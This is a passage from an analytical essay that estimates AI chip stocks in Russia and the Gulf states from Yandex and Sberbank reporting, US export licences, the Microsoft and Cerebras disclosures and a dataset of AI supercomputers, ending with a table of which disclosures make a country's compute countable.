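The Bank of Russia, the central bank, has been pushing for more disclosure. Under a rule announced in its *Labels and ratings of securities* (2026), exchanges must label the shares and bonds of companies that withhold more than the government's resolutions allow, unless at least two agencies rate them. But the bank's first deputy governor, Vladimir Chistyukhin, does not expect full disclosure to return in the next few years (Interfax, 2025).

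### What Yandex and Sberbank still report

Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and its largest taxi service, trades on the Moscow Exchange and publishes a good deal of information. It has an incentive to do so because it sold 105 billion roubles of bonds in 2025. By its own assessment, it met four of the seven disclosure principles in the central bank's governance code that year, up from one in 2024.

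Yandex's *Annual Report — 2025* (2026) lists four large data centres with a combined capacity of more than 200 megawatts. It puts capital spending at 145.9 billion roubles, or about $1.8 billion at the late October 2026 rate of 81 roubles to the dollar. Capital and operating spending on Alice AI, the company's family of AI models, came to 55 billion roubles.

The last two figures give rough ceilings:

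- 55 billion roubles is about $680 million. If all of it had gone on chips at $25,000 per H100e, it would have bought 27,000 H100e in the year.
- 200 megawatts, at CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per chip, would power about 136,000 H100s.

The real numbers must be well below both ceilings, because the 55 billion includes running costs, Russian buyers probably pay more than $25,000 since their chips come through intermediaries, and the data centres also run search, taxis and online shopping. The ceilings are still informative when compared with Tencent, which probably bought between 110,000 and 290,000 H100e in a single quarter of 2026.

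Yandex invested 115 billion roubles in the first nine months of 2026, according to its *Яндекс объявляет финансовые результаты за III квартал 2026 года* (2026). Its cash-flow statement shows 86.9 billion for the same months a year earlier (Yandex, 2025), so spending rose by about a third if the two figures cover the same items.

In October 2026, drones struck several of Yandex's data centres and damaged some of the equipment. Yandex said it would not raise capital spending in 2026 because it had already bought reserve capacity. It also withdrew its 2026 forecasts for revenue and operating profit, as Kommersant's *«Яндекс» отозвал прежние прогнозы по выручке и EBITDA после атак на дата-центры* (2026) reports. The annual report's forecast of about 20% revenue growth was already hard to meet, because it would have required growth of 28% in the last quarter, after 12% in the third.

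Any count based on spending still includes chips destroyed in the drone attacks until their owner writes them off. Yandex was still assessing the damage when it published.

Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat models, reports what it earns from AI but not what it spends on it. It put its gains from AI at about 1.5 trillion roubles ($18.5 billion) over three years (Prime's *Сбербанк за три года заработал 1,5 триллиона рублей на ИИ, заявил Греф*, 2026) and expects about 500 billion roubles in 2026 alone (Nezavisimaya Gazeta's *Сбер на искусственном интеллекте в этом году заработает около 500 миллиардов рублей*, 2026). Its strategy for 2027 to 2029 stresses AI but does not give the sum it will invest (Kommersant's *Сбербанк потратится на ИИ в необъявленных объемах*, 2026). The reported gains cannot be used to estimate how many chips the bank has, because they depend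 on how it decides what its profits would have been without AI, and a large number makes its management look good.

### The suppliers that left

Nvidia and AMD stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, and that August Nvidia told investors that it did not sell to customers there. No chip has been made for Russia as the H20 was for China, so there is no revenue figure to divide by a price to estimate how many chips Russia bought. Any Nvidia chip that reaches Russia appears in the company's accounts as a sale to a customer elsewhere.

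Yandex's Russian business has also dropped out of American filings. A Dutch parent company listed on Nasdaq owned it until July 2024, when a Russian consortium bought it for $5.4 billion, according to Stolyarov and Teterevleva in *Russia's Yandex reports Q3 revenue rises by 36%*. The parent kept the foreign business, renamed itself Nebius and now rents out AI chips. It spent $4.07 billion on property and equipment in 2025, up from $0.81 billion, according to results reproduced in *Yandex Aktie*, a page on a German share-price site. That was more than twice what the Russian business spent that year.

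Published figures for Russian AI compute are scarce, and the official one is easy to misread. Russia's national AI strategy, revised in 2024, put the country's supercomputing power at 0.073 exaflops in 2022 and set a target of at least 1 exaflop by 2030. The 2022 figure almost exactly matches the combined speed of the seven Russian machines then on the Top500, which ranks supercomputers by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic. Three of them belonged to Yandex and had 3,776 A100s in total. At the speed per chip of those three, 0.073 exaflops equals about 5,500 A100s, or 1,700 H100e. If the target uses the same measure, it equals about 24,000 H100e, less than 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate for China today.

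The real total is higher because chips have kept arriving. Bloomberg reported in October 2024, from trade records, that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped Russia 1,111 advanced Dell servers, each with eight AI chips, in five months. The servers were worth about $300 million. If all the chips were H100s, this route alone supplied about 8,900 H100e, five times the official figure for the whole country. Although Dell is a listed company, its accounts could not have shown these shipments.

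Russia therefore probably has at least 10,000 H100e. The evidence doesn't support an upper limit, because Sberbank doesn't publish a figure comparable to the megawatts Yandex reports.

### The Gulf through American disclosures

The main builders of AI compute in the Gulf are G42, in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, which is owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Neither is listed on a stock exchange, so nearly all the reliable information about their chips comes from the US government or American companies.

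Nvidia's most prominent disclosure, its figure for "sovereign AI" (sales to national AI projects), is the least useful here because it combines the Gulf with Europe and Asia. In August 2025, Nvidia expected these sales to exceed $20 billion in the year to January 2026. Its table of sales by country doesn't help either. Customers based outside the United States, Taiwan and China brought in only about $4.3 billion in total that year, so most of the sovereign revenue must have gone through server makers and cloud companies based in those three places.

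Export licences are more informative. The US has required them for advanced chips going to the Gulf since 2023. It usually keeps the details confidential, but in November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that G42 and Humain could each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is up to 87,500 H100e each.

A licence sets a limit and doesn't show that any chips were delivered, but it can be compared with the companies' announced plans. That same month, Humain was planning for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years in Saudi Arabia and the United States, about 17 times what its licence allowed. G42's best-known project is Stargate UAE, a data centre for OpenAI with a first phase of 200 megawatts. At the density Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's site in Texas, that phase would hold about 173,000 H100e, twice what G42's licence allowed. Both projects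 depended on Washington approving more chips.

Microsoft gave the best figures for any Gulf country, covering its own chips in the UAE. In November 2025 it said it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there and had licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more, which together equal about 26,000 H100e. It also said its capital spending on data centres there would exceed $4.6 billion by the end of the year.

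Microsoft's spending and chip count are both known for one country, so they can be used to test the capital-spending method. The low estimate for Tencent assumed that 30% of spending goes on chips. At $25,000 per H100e, even that share of Microsoft's $4.6 billion would buy 55,000 H100e, more than twice the number it had installed and licensed combined. Microsoft may have been constructing buildings before buying the chips for them, and much of its cloud business there doesn't need AI chips. The ranges calculated earlier for Tencent and Alibaba could be too high for similar reasons.

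A supplier's prospectus can reveal even more about an unlisted buyer. Cerebras, an American maker of very large AI chips, first applied to list its shares in September 2024. Its prospectus showed that G42 had provided 83% of its $78.7 million revenue in 2023 and 87% of its $136.4 million revenue in the first half of 2024, a total of about $184 million in 18 months. But much of the equipment went into data centres in California and Texas, so a count by owner would credit it to the UAE and a count by location to the United States.

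Epoch AI's ownership data doesn't separate the Gulf from other buyers. It lists the largest American cloud companies, xAI and China individually, and groups nearly everyone else, including G42, Humain and Yandex, under "Other", for which it has no full breakdown. Microsoft's chips in the UAE count as Microsoft's.

### Public records of AI supercomputers

Another way to estimate computing power without relying on company accounts is to count supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) covers about 500 of them, identified from company announcements, the Top500 and web searches. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset, China about 15%, and all other countries together about 10%.

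The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and adding one large machine can shift the shares noticeably. China's machines in it total 110,000 H100e, or 550,000 to 1.1 million when scaled up for the missing 80% to 90%. This loosely agrees with Epoch AI's count from filings, which rose from 244,000 at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025 and would have passed 600,000 around March 2025 if it grew steadily.

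The shares also depend on the unit. The 75% and 15% are based on speed in 16-bit arithmetic, by which the United States has five times as much compute as China. In H100e the totals are 850,000 and 110,000, so the United States has nearly eight times as much. The conversion to H100e gives less weight to chips that can't work in 8 bits, and the Chinese machines probably contain more of them.

The entry rule is a bigger problem for countries with little compute. A machine is listed only if it had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it started up. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new machine needed about 2,000 H100s, or 6,400 A100s. Yandex's three 2021 machines combined would have fallen short, so Russia could have built a dozen clusters of that size in 2025 without any being listed.

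Owners also disclose less than they used to. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, and companies announce much less than governments and universities do. Pilz and colleagues found about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. They suggest that Chinese owners may have grown more secretive, though they don't think this has hurt the dataset's coverage. The Top500 depends on voluntary entries, and Chinese centres largely stopped submitting new machines after the US began blacklisting the centres. An owner that relies on restricted chips gains little from being ranked and could lose its supplier. Gulf companies, by contrast, announce machines years before they exist.

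### Which disclosures make a country countable

| Case | Listed buyers | Listed foreign suppliers reporting the sales | What outsiders can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, to mid-2025 | Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu | Nvidia, AMD | A count of legal imports, with a fairly narrow range |
| Russia, since 2022 | Yandex, Sberbank | None | Ceilings from one company's spending and power |
| UAE | None of the main builders | Microsoft, Cerebras | Counts for single projects, and a licence limit |
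| Saudi Arabia | None of the main builders | Nvidia, AMD, mostly through announcements | Plans, and a licence limit |

Disclosures from a listed supplier are more useful for estimating compute than those from a listed buyer, because suppliers' figures are closer to chip counts, while buyers' figures are for spending that may include buildings. But the supplier has to report something specific, such as sales of a chip made for one market or sales to one named customer, and Nvidia's sovereign AI total is not that specific. When both supplier and buyer report, analysts can check one set of figures against the other. Microsoft's figures for the UAE show how large the correction can be.

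Disclosures by a listed shareholder may not reveal much about Humain's compute. Aramco, the listed Saudi oil company, signed a preliminary agreement in October 2025 to take a significant minority stake in Humain. If Aramco completes the purchase, its accounts will include its share of Humain's profit or loss, probably as one line among much larger ones, but it will not have to disclose how many chips Humain has.
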